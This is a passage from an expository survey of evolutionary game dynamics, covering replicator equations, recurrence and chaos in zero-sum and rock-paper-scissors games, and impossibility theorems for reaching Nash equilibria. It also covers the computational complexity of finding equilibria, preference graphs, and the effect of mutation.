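Physicists call such systems *Hamiltonian*. Hofbauer proved in 1996 that the two-population replicator equation is Hamiltonian if the game has an interior equilibrium and is either a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, or a *partnership game*, in which both sides always receive the same payoff (restated in Alishah and Duarte, *Hamiltonian Evolutionary Games*, 2015). A game also qualifies as zero-sum or partnership if it takes that form after changing one side's unit of payoff, adding or removing bonuses that don't depend on the recipient's own strategy,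 or both.

### Why zero-sum games keep returning

In a zero-sum game the second population's payoff table is $-A$. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two populations' mixtures at an interior equilibrium, and define

$$H = \sum_i p_i\log x_i + \sum_j q_j\log y_j.$$

Along any path of the replicator equation,

$$\dot H = \left(p^{T}Ay - x^{T}Ay\right) + \left(x^{T}Ay - x^{T}Aq\right) = p^{T}Ay - x^{T}Aq.$$

All of the second population's strategies do equally well against $p$, so $p^{T}Ay$ is the same number for every $y$. By the same reasoning, $x^{T}Aq$ equals this same number for every $x$, so $H$ never changes. Since $H$ would fall to minus infinity if any share went to zero, every path stays a minimum distance from the boundary, and no strategy dies out.

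*Poincaré recurrence* follows from this bound together with the preservation of volume. Take a small blob of starting states and consider its images after 1, 2, 3 and more units of time, with the speeds rescaled so that volumes stay the same. These images have equal volume and all lie in the bounded region given by $H$, which has finite volume, so two of them must overlap. If the images at times 5 and 12 overlap, tracing the paths back by 5 units shows that the image at time 7 overlaps the original blob, so some states have returned. Applying the same argument to the states that never return shows that their volume is zero. Almost every path therefore returns arbitrarily close to its starting state, again and again. The argument gives no useful limit on how long a return takes.

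Each condition matters. In a zero-sum game without an interior equilibrium, strategies that no equilibrium uses die out, so a path that starts with them can't return. Partnership games also have a conserved quantity, but it doesn't keep paths away from the boundary. For example, the two-population hawk-dove game has the same payoff differences as a partnership game. With hawk shares $s$ and $r$, the ratio of $s^2(1-s)$ to $r^2(1-r)$ never changes, yet one population ends up all hawk and the other all dove.

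Recurrence also depends on continuous time. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) cites proofs that standard learning rules can diverge or become chaotic in zero-sum games. These include work by Bailey and Piliouras and by Cheung and Piliouras on rules that update in discrete steps.

### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Recurrent paths in a square are closed loops, but in four dimensions a path can return close to its start without closing, and the motion in between may be regular or chaotic. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found both kinds of motion in rock-paper-scissors. They modelled two individual learners who each gradually change the probabilities of the three moves, but under their assumptions this learning follows the two-population replicator equation.

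A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, as usual, but a tie is worth $\epsilon_x$ to the first player and $\epsilon_y$ to the second, both between −1 and 1. Sato and colleagues give the example of two broadcasters competing for the same time slot, with an audience that prefers sports to news, news to drama and drama to sports. If both choose the same kind of programme, the one with the better programme gets the larger audience. The game has only one Nash equilibrium, whatever the tie parameters are, and in it both players choose each move with probability one third.

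Let $P$ be the product of all six shares and $T=\sum_i x_iy_i$ the probability of a tie. Then

$$\frac{\dot P}{P} = (\epsilon_x+\epsilon_y)(1-3T).$$

The game is zero-sum if $\epsilon_x=-\epsilon_y=\epsilon$, and $P$ is then constant. This leaves three dimensions for each path, still enough for chaos.

Sato and colleagues used *Poincaré sections* to see the shape of the paths. They marked each point where a path crossed a chosen surface in the state space. A regular path winds around a doughnut-shaped surface, so its marks lie along a curve, while the marks of a chaotic path scatter over an area. In 25 runs with $\epsilon=0$, all the paths were regular. When they repeated the runs with $\epsilon = 0.25$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, some of the doughnuts broke up, and the paths that started on them wandered through a much larger region.

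They also computed *Lyapunov exponents*, the average rates at which small differences between paths grow or shrink. A positive exponent indicates chaos. In all runs the first player began with half rock and the second with half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors. Only the split between paper and scissors in the first player's other half varied:

| First player's initial share of paper | Largest exponent, $\epsilon=0$ | $\epsilon=0.25$ | $\epsilon=0.5$ |
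|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 2% | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 3% | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 4% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| 5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The exact exponents at $\epsilon=0$ are zero, so the values of 0.001 are numerical error. The larger values are well above that error, and the four exponents of each path sum to nearly zero, as they must when the dynamics preserve volume. With an exponent of 0.062, a small difference doubles about every 11 units of time, which is roughly the duration of one small loop around the equilibrium.

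With $\epsilon=0.5$, changing the initial share of paper from 4 to 5 percent turns a chaotic path into a regular one. A regular path lies arbitrarily close to any chaotic one, so an observer who knows the payoffs exactly but the shares only approximately may be unable to tell which kind of motion will follow. Long-run average payoffs don't distinguish the two, because they equal the Nash equilibrium payoff on every path.

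Sato and colleagues argue that chaos also makes the learning model more believable. If an opponent's behaviour follows a regular pattern, even a crude forecaster can exploit it, so real people would probably abandon a learning rule that produced such patterns. Chaotic behaviour is much harder to exploit. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at the Nash equilibrium or in chaos.

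### Ever longer stays near the corners

A *heteroclinic cycle* is a ring of saddles with a path leading from each saddle to the next. In a single population playing rock-paper-scissors, the all-rock, all-paper and all-scissors states form such a cycle. If the cycle attracts nearby paths, the system lingers near one saddle and then moves quickly to the next, and each stay is longer than the last.

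The stays lengthen because a path comes closer to the saddles with each round. A path arrives at a corner close to one edge and leaves close to the next. Near the corner, its distance from the first edge grows exponentially, so a path that arrives at distance $d$ from that edge takes time proportional to $\log(1/d)$ to leave. Meanwhile, it moves closer to the next edge. In a square, each corner multiplies $\log(1/d)$ by the rate of approach divided by the rate of departure. The cycle attracts if the product of these factors around the ring exceeds 1.

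One of the random games of Song and colleagues has an attracting cycle through all four corners of the square. Its coefficients give factors of about 4.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 2.4, whose product is about 121, so each round takes about 121 times as long as the one before. A distance of 0.01 shrinks to about $10^{-242}$ after one round. No real population could contain so small a share of a strategy, so the strategy would die out long before then. An attracting heteroclinic cycle therefore describes a real population reasonably well only for the first few switches, unless mutation or immigration brings the rare strategies back.

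That game includes meetings within each population. If individuals meet only members of the other population, a population's payoff advantage is constant along each edge where only its own shares change. The state then leaves each corner at the same rate as it approaches the next, so the product around the ring is 1. The cycle in matching pennies is therefore neutral, consistent with the closed loops inside it.

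With three strategies per population, cross-population games can have attracting cycles. Sato and colleagues found one in rock-paper-scissors when the tie payoffs had a negative sum, at $\epsilon_x=-0.1$ and $\epsilon_y=0.05$. The players moved from rock to paper to scissors, and the length of their stay at each strategy grew linearly with time. With the signs reversed, the path approached the boundary and the stays still lengthened on average, but irregularly.

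### What a third population adds

Adding a third population weakens the link between zero-sum conflict and recurrence. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who has no choices to make and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. A hawk-dove game with this third player is zero-sum, yet one of the original populations still evolves toward all hawks and the other toward all doves. The constancy of $H$ depended on there being only two players, so that one player's loss was the other's gain. Manfred Plank wrote a 1997 paper on qualitative differences between two-player and $n$-player replicator dynamics.

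The mechanical structure survives if players meet in pairs and each pair's game is zero-sum, perhaps after rescaling, with an equilibrium of the right kind. Alishah and Duarte proved this for any number of populations. One of their examples has three populations in a cube:

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot x &= x(1-x)\left(\tfrac34-\tfrac94y+z\right),\\
\dot y &= y(1-y)\left(\tfrac52x+3z-\tfrac{13}4\right),\\
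\dot z &= z(1-z)\left(\tfrac{11}4-\tfrac54x-\tfrac{27}8y\right).
\end{aligned}$$

Hamiltonian motion pairs positions with momenta, and a cube has one dimension too many for that. The extra dimension gives a second conserved quantity. Here it is

$$-\tfrac32\log\frac{x}{1-x}+\tfrac12\log\frac{y}{1-y}+\log\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

Each value of this quantity defines a surface in the cube, and each surface contains one rest point surrounded by closed loops. So although a three-dimensional system can in principle be chaotic, conserved quantities can still rule chaos out.

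Three-player matching pennies behaves quite differently. The first player wins by matching the second, the second by matching the third, and the third by *not* matching the first. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the three shares of heads, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss,

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot x&=2x(1-x)(2y-1),\\
\dot y&=2y(1-y)(2z-1),\\
\dot z&=-2z(1-z)(2x-1).
\end{aligned}$$

At the equilibrium, where all shares are one half, the eigenvalues are the three solutions of $\lambda^3=-1$, which are −1 and about $0.5\pm0.87i$. The populations spiral away from the equilibrium, and their distance from it doubles about every 1.4 units of time, whereas the two-player game has only neutral loops. Volume is still preserved after rescaling, because contraction along one direction offsets expansion along the other two.

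Near the edges of the cube, the populations follow a heteroclinic cycle through six corners. Starting from all heads, the third population switches to tails, then the second, then the first, and then they switch back in the same order. Because the logarithms of the heads-to-tails ratios change at almost constant speeds of ±2 there, each stay near a corner lasts about as long as the previous two together, as in the Fibonacci sequence. The stays therefore lengthen by about 62 percent at each switch, and a full round of six takes about 18 times as long as the one before.

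### How often learning fails to settle

Rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies both cycle, but they might be exceptions that theorists like for that reason. In the random games that Song and colleagues studied, less than 1 percent of those with two populations and 1.3 percent of those with three had no stable equilibrium, although each population had only two strategies.

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied two players with 50 moves each, which gives 98 dimensions. They drew the payoffs from a normal distribution and varied the correlation Γ between the two players' payoffs, where −1 means a zero-sum game and 0 means unrelated payoffs. The players learned by *experience-weighted attraction*, a rule that experimental economists have fitted to human play. Each move $i$ has a score $Q_i$, which a player updates by

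$$Q_i(t+1)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t)+\text{payoff to move } i,$$

and the player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_i}$. The parameter $\alpha$ is the rate at which the player forgets, and $\beta$ measures how strongly choices respond to the scores. Without forgetting, the rule corresponds to the replicator dynamics.

The players usually settled down when they forgot quickly and the game was close to zero-sum. When they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated, they usually ended in cycles or chaos. The most complicated chaos occurred with little forgetting and Γ near −0.6, and Galla and Farmer could not explain why it occurred at that value. In one such run, a move was played often in bursts, separated by long periods in which its probability fell as low as $10^{-72}$. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method, because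 a player would need an unrealistic amount of data to forecast an opponent whose behaviour varies in so many dimensions.

In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) extended the analysis to more players. They calculated that when the players' payoffs are unrelated and each player has very many moves, a unique equilibrium is stable only if $\alpha/\beta$ exceeds $\sqrt{e(p-1)}$, where $p$ is the number of players and $\beta$ is scaled to the size of the game. The threshold is 1.6 for two players and 4.9 for ten. In two-player zero-sum games, any forgetting is enough for stability, but with three or more players chaos persists at low rates of forgetting.

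Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, looked for a feature of the payoff tables that predicts these failures. Suppose that two players take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last move. They end either at an equilibrium in which each uses a single strategy or in a *best-reply cycle*, such as the one in matching pennies. With two moves each and unrelated payoffs, the best replies can form 16 equally likely patterns, and two of them contain a cycle. The formula of Pangallo and colleagues gives:

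| Moves per player | Games with at least one best-reply cycle, Γ = 0 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 30 | 84% |

With 30 moves, 36 percent of games have no single-strategy equilibrium. Competition makes cycles more common. With 10 moves and Γ = −0.7, only 2.7 percent of games have no cycles.

Pangallo and colleagues then simulated six learning rules, including the two-population replicator dynamics, on 1,000 random games with 20 moves per player and 100 starting states each. They grouped the games by the number and length of their cycles. The share of cycles among a game's possible outcomes accounted for more than 75 percent of the variation in how often each rule failed to converge. This prediction is statistical, so individual games could behave differently. Under the replicator dynamics, the paths that failed to converge usually looked like heteroclinic cycles, in which one strategy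 after another takes over for longer and longer periods.

The two studies' results on competition seem to conflict, since Galla and Farmer found stability near Γ = −1 and Pangallo and colleagues found mostly cycles in competitive games. Memory probably explains much of the difference. In the units of Sanders and colleagues, Pangallo and colleagues set $\alpha/\beta$ to about 0.18, far below the threshold of 1.6, so their players had long memories. Forgetting can stabilize play, but Pangallo and colleagues note that players with very short memories can settle on nearly random play, far from any Nash equilibrium.

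All these frequencies describe games with random payoffs. Pangallo and colleagues compare their approach with Robert May's work on random ecosystems. Those ecosystems tended to be unstable, although many real ones persist. The designers of markets, auctions and traffic rules may have avoided cycles, but nobody has shown that real games have none.

### Replicator dynamics can imitate other systems

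Andrade and colleagues asked the reverse question: given some pattern of motion, is there a game that produces it? Their theorem covers any smooth system of differential equations whose state space can be deformed smoothly into a simplex. For any such system, any desired accuracy and any finite length of time, some payoff matrix makes the single-population replicator dynamics follow that system on part of its own state space. The construction has four steps:

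1. Approximate the given equations by polynomials.
2. Write each variable's speed as the variable times a growth rate. The growth rates are then sums of products of powers of the variables.
3. Treat each such product as a new variable. If $z=x^ay^b$, then $\dot z/z=a\,\dot x/x+b\,\dot y/y$, so all growth rates become linear in the new variables.
4. Apply a change of variables, due to Hofbauer, that turns equations with linear growth rates into a replicator equation with one more strategy.

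One example is a game with 11 strategies that reproduces the Lorenz equations, a three-variable system famous for its butterfly-shaped chaotic attractor. These equations are already polynomials, so the game needs no approximation.

The theorem concerns one population and only partly carries over to two. If two populations play a symmetric game and start with the same strategy shares, they follow the single-population equation, so they can trace out the butterfly too. But when each population interacts only with the other, the dynamics preserve volume after rescaling, so no set in the interior, including the butterfly, can attract all the states around it.

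The theorem means that when there are many strategies, we can predict very little about long-run behaviour from the replicator equation alone. Useful forecasts have to draw on the particular payoffs. For example, a strict equilibrium attracts nearby states, and a zero-sum game has a conserved quantity. Knowing that players do well on average doesn't narrow the possibilities either. Under the replicator dynamics, a player's average payoff is eventually at most negligibly below that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight, and Andrade and colleagues point out that this remains true while the players move around the butterfly.

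*No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* proves that replicator dynamics in matrix games can carry out any computation. Therefore, no algorithm can decide for every game and starting state whether the path will ever reach a given region. Statistical forecasts may still be possible in chaotic games. An *invariant measure* can describe the fraction of time a system spends in each part of its state space, even when nobody can predict where it will be at a given moment. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026) applies this idea to games.

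## Can any adjustment process be sure to reach a Nash equilibrium?

The replicator dynamics circle the equilibrium of matching pennies, spiral away from it in the three-player version, and can be chaotic in rock-paper-scissors. Economists searched for decades for an adjustment rule that leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, and two theorems largely explain why they didn't find one.

### Populations that react only to their own payoffs

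The problem is trivial if any rule is allowed. If a game has only one Nash equilibrium $x^*$, the rule $\dot x = x^*-x$ moves every state straight towards it. But $x^*$ depends on all the payoff tables, so hosts that followed this rule would have to respond to the parasites' payoffs as well as their own. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a process *uncoupled* if each population's motion depends only on the current state and that population's own payoff table. The replicator dynamics are uncoupled. Bauer and colleagues point out that a population following them needs no information about the other populations, which affect it only through its own payoffs.

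Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth uncoupled process converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. Convergence here also requires the process to pass the linear test at the equilibrium.

Their proof uses a game by James Jordan with three populations, whose members each show heads or tails. Members of the first population want to differ from the second, members of the second from the third, and members of the third from the first. A match earns 0, tails against heads earns 1, and heads against tails earns $a_1$, $a_2$ or $a_3$ in the first, second and third populations respectively. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the populations' shares of heads, in the same order, the advantage of heads over tails in the first population is $a_1(1-y)-y$, which is zero at $y=a_1/(1+a_1)$. The first population's payoffs therefore determine the second population's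 equilibrium share. Similarly, $a_3$ determines the first population's equilibrium share, $x=a_3/(1+a_3)$. If $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are all 1, every equilibrium share is one half, and the game is three-player matching pennies with different labels and units.

Suppose that some smooth uncoupled process converges in all games of this kind.

1. Start with $a_1=a_2=a_3=1$ and change only $a_3$, say to 1.5. The equilibrium moves to $x=0.6$, $y=z=0.5$, and the process must be at rest there.
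2. The first population's payoffs are the same in both games. Because the process is uncoupled, the first population's speed at this state is also the same in both games, so it is zero in the original game too.
3. Other values of $a_3$ give other values of $x$. In the original game, the first population is therefore at rest whenever $y=z=0.5$, whatever its own share near one half. Its speed doesn't respond to its own share.
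4. The same holds for the other two populations, so all the diagonal entries of the matrix in the linear test are zero. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of these entries, so their real parts can't all be negative, and the equilibrium fails the test.

Zeros on the diagonal also appeared in the cross-population replicator equations, but here they follow from uncoupledness alone. Unlike earlier negative results, Hart and Mas-Colell's does not assume that better strategies gain share.

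The changes to $a_3$ can be arbitrarily small, so no process of this kind can reach equilibrium even in all games close to Jordan's. A given process may still converge in many other games. The theorem doesn't cover processes that involve chance or memory of earlier states. Individuals who know the current state and their own payoffs can tell whether they would gain by switching, so together they can recognize a Nash equilibrium, where nobody would gain, but in the processes the theorem covers, this information isn't enough to lead them to one reliably.

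### Dropping the restriction

In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) allowed each population to respond to the payoffs of all populations. They required only that the process be continuous and deterministic, that the next state depend on the current one alone, and that every Nash equilibrium be a rest point.

Their theorem depends on what "converge" means, and the relevant idea is *chain recurrence*. A state is chain recurrent if the system can start there and return with the help of occasional nudges, however small the nudges are. Rest points and states on closed loops are chain recurrent, and so are some less obvious states. For example, suppose every state in a disc moves straight up until it reaches the rim, and every state on the rim is at rest. Tiny nudges can carry a state down along the rim to the bottom, from where it can cross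 the disc again, so every state in the disc is chain recurrent.

Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that every system of this kind approaches its chain-recurrent states, and that some "height" function falls along every path outside them. Milionis and colleagues therefore call a process Nash convergent if some height function has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other and falls whenever the state isn't a Nash equilibrium. The disc doesn't meet this definition if its rim is the set of equilibria, because each path would start and end at the same height, so the height couldn't fall along it.

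The theorem states that some games have no Nash-convergent process at all. The proof uses a game by Kohlberg and Mertens (1986):

| | Second: A | Second: B | Second: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: A | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| First: B | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| First: C | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Strategy A is never worse than the others. It ties with B when the other population doesn't use A, and with C when the other population doesn't use C. These ties link six pairs of strategies into a ring: AA, CA, CB, BB, BC, AC and back to AA. At each step one population shifts between two equally good strategies, and the Nash equilibria are exactly these six pairs and the mixtures along the steps between them.

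The state space has no holes, so one can stretch a membrane across the ring. A Nash convergent process would eventually carry the whole membrane into a thin tube around the ring, while the ring stayed at rest. The membrane would then span the ring without leaving the tube, which is impossible unless it tears, and a continuous process doesn't tear it.

How much this rules out depends on how convergence is defined. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, stress that the theorem uses the strictest of several definitions. If convergence only requires every path to end at some equilibrium, a suitable process exists in every game, since all states can head for one chosen equilibrium. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, however, small shocks could then carry the populations around in repeated cycles, as in the disc.

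Exact ties are also rare, and nearly every game has only isolated equilibria. Milionis and colleagues therefore turned to *approximate* equilibria, at which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by switching. The ring then thickens into a tube, and the same argument applies as long as the tube has a hole. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, computations in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, show that the hole remains open at least up to ε = 0.09 and closes before 0.12. Small changes in the payoffs don't close it, so this version of the argument covers games without exact ties. But it requires every approximate equilibrium to be a rest point, which is a strong requirement. The replicator dynamics, for example, don't meet it, because they keep moving at interior states close to an equilibrium.

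### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

For games with isolated equilibria, Milionis and colleagues give a process that converges to a Nash equilibrium. From any starting state, the populations move straight towards one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to what the players could still gain by switching strategies. However, the populations need to know the equilibrium in advance, so the difficulty is now in computing it.

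Finding a Nash equilibrium belongs to a class of search problems called PPAD. Each problem in the class can be represented as a vast network of separate paths and loops, where one is given an end of a path and must find another end. Another end always exists, but the path to it may be exponentially long. The hardest problems in the class are called *PPAD-complete*. If any of them could be solved in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, every problem in PPAD could be. As *Pure-Circuit* (2022) recounts, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete if the permitted error is exponentially small, and Chen, Deng and Teng proved that it remains hard when the error shrinks only polynomially as the game grows.

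Linear programming quickly finds a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but zero-sum games with more populations can be hard to solve. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved the first PPAD-hardness results for zero-sum games between two teams whose members interact in pairs.

These results assume only that PPAD has no fast algorithm. Some claims about approximate equilibria used a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, the time needed to solve 3-SAT with $n$ variables grows like $2^{cn}$ for some positive $c$, where 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. ETH is false: OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*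 (2026) gives another, with an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$.

In two-player games, an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium with a fixed error, such as 0.01, in *quasi-polynomial* time, roughly $N^{\log N}$ for $N$ strategies. This is slower than polynomial time but far faster than exponential. ETH had implied that no polynomial-time algorithm could find such an equilibrium that also has a high total payoff. That argument can no longer rely on ETH, but this does not imply that a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

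The usual ETH argument never applied directly to approximate equilibria without the payoff condition. *Settling the Complexity of Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2017) assumed instead that the path problem behind PPAD takes exponential time. The refutation of ETH also undermines this assumption, because a path problem described by a circuit with $n$ gates can be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem with a number of variables proportional to $n$, which the new algorithms solve in $2^{o(n)}$ time. Rubinstein's conclusion could still hold under a weaker assumption that allows small savings in the exponent, but whether that assumption is true depends on how large the savings can become.

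Nothing has changed in practice yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

Even if equilibria are hard to compute, a simple process might still reach one by taking exponentially many easy steps. Biggar and colleagues ask whether each step can be easy to compute. For the process that heads straight for one equilibrium, it almost certainly can't. One step from any state gives a line through the equilibrium, and they found a fast way to locate an equilibrium on a given line. If the step were easy to compute, the equilibrium would be too, and every problem in PPAD would have a fast algorithm.

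They proved a more general result for processes with a height function. If both the step and the height were easy to compute, step-by-step improvement would solve every problem in PPAD, which complexity theorists consider unlikely. They conjecture that if the steps alone were easy to compute, every problem in PPAD would have a fast algorithm. The conjecture is still open, and they show that the most common method of proof will probably not settle it, because one can build a convergent process whose steps at any moderate number of chosen states give no information about where the equilibrium is.

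### What can be had instead

One way around the theorems is to use a random process. Milionis and colleagues note that even repeated jumps to random states will eventually come as close to an equilibrium as one likes, but this can take a very long time. With ten populations of two strategies each, a random jump lands within 0.05 of a given interior equilibrium in every share with probability $0.1^{10}$, or about once in ten billion jumps. Better searches exist. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studied random processes that respect the uncoupled restriction, and according to Milionis and colleagues, one of them converges to approximate equilibria with probability 1. A process by Foster and Young is near equilibrium most of the time but leaves infinitely often. Random search also has a drawback as a model of evolution, because most of its moves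 have nothing to do with success.

Another way is to settle for a weaker kind of equilibrium. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two hawk-dove players will be the hawk, and each learns only its own role. Neither gains by departing from its role, for the same reason that hawks in one population and doves in the other form a strict equilibrium. With the standard payoffs, each earns 9 on average. This arrangement is a *correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over combinations of strategies in which no player who learns its own part gains by departing from it.

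Play can approach such a distribution without a coin. Suppose each player tracks its regrets, meaning how much more it would have earned on average if it had used a certain other strategy every time it used a given one. If all these regrets shrink to zero, the long-run record of joint play satisfies the definition of a correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell cite several uncoupled rules that achieve this, and they suggest that some coordination has to be present either in the process or in the equilibrium. Only the record converges, though, and it may approach the set of correlated equilibria without settling at any one of them. The players can go on changing their behaviour for ever. The replicator dynamics give a still weaker guarantee, which compares average payoffs only with those of the best fixed strategy.

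Convergence to an actual Nash equilibrium is possible if one restricts the class of games. In a *potential game*, whenever a player switches strategy, a single function shared by all players changes by exactly the amount that player gains or loses. Hawk-dove contests between two populations have such a function, which equals 0 for two doves, 6 for a hawk and a dove, and 3 for two hawks. A dove that becomes a hawk against a dove gains 6, and a hawk that becomes a dove against a hawk gains 3, which are also the increases in the function. Under the replicator dynamics, the average of this function rises at a rate equal to the variance of payoffs within the first population plus that within the second. The average therefore rises until all the strategies in use in each population earn the same payoff.

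Hart and Mas-Colell explain why their theorem does not apply to such classes. In a potential game or a two-player zero-sum game, a player's own payoffs carry information about the other's, so requiring the dynamics to be uncoupled restricts them much less. Convergence still depends on the rule, since the replicator dynamics circle the equilibrium in matching pennies, whereas some learning rules that also use the previous period's play converge in every two-player zero-sum game. A modeller also has to know that the game belongs to the class, and there is no reason to expect hosts and parasites to play a potential game. Finally, a process can approach a point near the equilibrium instead of the equilibrium itself, as the replicator dynamics do when mutation is added.

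### Predicting attractors from a graph

If populations need not reach an equilibrium, a theory could instead predict where they go. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, proposed replacing equilibria with chain-recurrent sets. The proposal covers every game, but small changes in the dynamics can alter these sets. Milionis and colleagues later argued for a coarser description. An *attractor*, a set of states that draws in all nearby paths, is more robust.

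Attractors of the replicator dynamics turn out to have a close connection with a simple diagram, the *preference graph*. Its points are the combinations in which each population uses a single strategy. An arrow joins two combinations if they differ in one population's strategy, and it points to the one that this population prefers. In the following game, each of two players can play matching pennies or stay out:

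| | Second: heads | Second: tails | Second: out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| First: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, −2 |
| First: out | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | 1, 1 |

From heads–heads, the second player prefers tails. The first player then prefers tails, the second prefers heads, and the first prefers heads again. No arrow leaves this loop of four combinations, because a player who stayed out alone would get −2. No arrow leaves out–out either. Arrows lead from each of the other four combinations to both the loop and out–out. A *sink equilibrium* is a group of combinations that can all reach each other along arrows and that no arrow leaves. This game has two sink equilibria, the loop and out–out.

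The game has three Nash equilibria: out–out, an even mix of heads and tails in both populations, and a mixture in which two thirds of each population stay out. Only out–out attracts nearby states. The graph, by contrast, lists the two possible long-run outcomes, staying out and circling in matching pennies.

Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, proved that every attractor of the replicator dynamics contains a sink equilibrium. Attractors that don't overlap contain different sinks, so there can't be more separate attractors than sinks. When a sink consists of all the combinations of some subset of strategies for each population, as both sinks do here, the corresponding face is one of the stable faces that Ritzberger and Weibull described. Biggar and Shames (2023), in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*, showed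 that the graph completely determines the attractor in zero-sum games. These games have exactly one sink and one attractor, which consists of all the mixtures whose combinations all lie in the sink.

The graph uses only the order of payoffs, which is easier to measure than their size. It also takes little computation to search. Ten populations with three strategies each have 59,049 strategy combinations, which form at most 590,490 pairs to compare. But the graph can't show where each starting state leads. In the example, if heads and tails are equally common in both populations, everybody ends up out when the share staying out starts above two thirds in each population, and nobody does when it starts below. Changing the −2 to −1.5 moves this threshold to three fifths without changing any arrows. The graph also doesn't show what happens inside an attractor. For ordinary matching pennies, neither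 the graph nor the method of stable faces excludes anything.

Adding probabilities to the arrows restores some of the missing detail. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019), a method for ranking game-playing programs, treats mutations as so rare that each population nearly always uses one strategy, and calculates how often a mutant strategy takes over. In the game of opera and movies, both populations choose the opera about half of the time and the movies about half of the time, and they almost never choose differently.

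The survey *Preference graphs* (2025) concludes that sink equilibria, not Nash equilibria, appear to govern the long-run behaviour of the replicator dynamics. Biggar and colleagues go further and propose defining the meaning of a game as a rule that turns any distribution of starting states into a distribution over attractors. In support, they conjecture that one fast algorithm can describe all the attractors of any game and that another can determine which attractor a given starting state leads to. Both conjectures are open, although researchers have solved an approximate version of the second. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a path will enter a given region, so the second conjecture can be true only if attractors are coarse enough to avoid this obstacle.

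## What do mutation, chance and unequal speeds change?

The replicator equation assumes that strategies are copied without error and that populations are so large that chance averages out. The multi-population equations above also assume that every population adjusts at the same speed. Small departures from these assumptions barely affect a strict equilibrium, because nearby states return to it at a definite rate. Nearby states do not return to the closed loops of matching pennies, so small departures can break the loops. They can also move the boundary between two basins of attraction, even when the equilibria stay in place.

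### Mutation

Bauer and colleagues add one term to the equation for strategy $h$ in population $i$:

$$\dot x_{ih} = x_{ih}\left(f_{ih}-\bar f_i\right) + M\,(c_{ih}-x_{ih}).$$

Members of every population drop their strategies at the same *mutation rate* $M$, and those in population $i$ draw strategy $h$ at random with probability $c_{ih}$. Every $c_{ih}$ is positive, so no strategy can stay extinct. As a simplification, the new strategy depends on neither the old one nor payoffs. Bauer and colleagues derive this *replicator-mutator equation* from a more general one by letting selection and mutation both become weak. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* obtains an additive mutation term from random processes in which individuals sometimes change strategy spontaneously.

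A rest point is now only approximately a Nash equilibrium. Selection and mutation must balance there, so

$$x_{ih}\left(f_{ih}-\bar f_i\right) = M\,(x_{ih}-c_{ih}) < M\,x_{ih}.$$

Dividing by $x_{ih}$ shows that no strategy's payoff exceeds its population's average by $M$ or more. With a mutation rate of 0.01, nobody could gain more than 0.01 by switching strategies.

Mutation also subtracts $M$ from each diagonal entry of the matrix in the linear test and leaves the other entries unchanged, so at any given state it lowers every eigenvalue by $M$. In matching pennies, if a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0 and mutants choose heads and tails equally often, the equilibrium stays at one half in both populations, and its eigenvalues change from $\pm i/2$ to $-M\pm i/2$. Small disturbances therefore shrink, and at $M=0.01$ they halve in about 69 units of time, or five and a half cycles.

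The populations also approach the equilibrium from distant states. Dividing the equations with mutation by $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$, as before, gives a flow that shrinks areas everywhere. The area inside a closed loop would stay constant under this flow, so no closed loop can remain.

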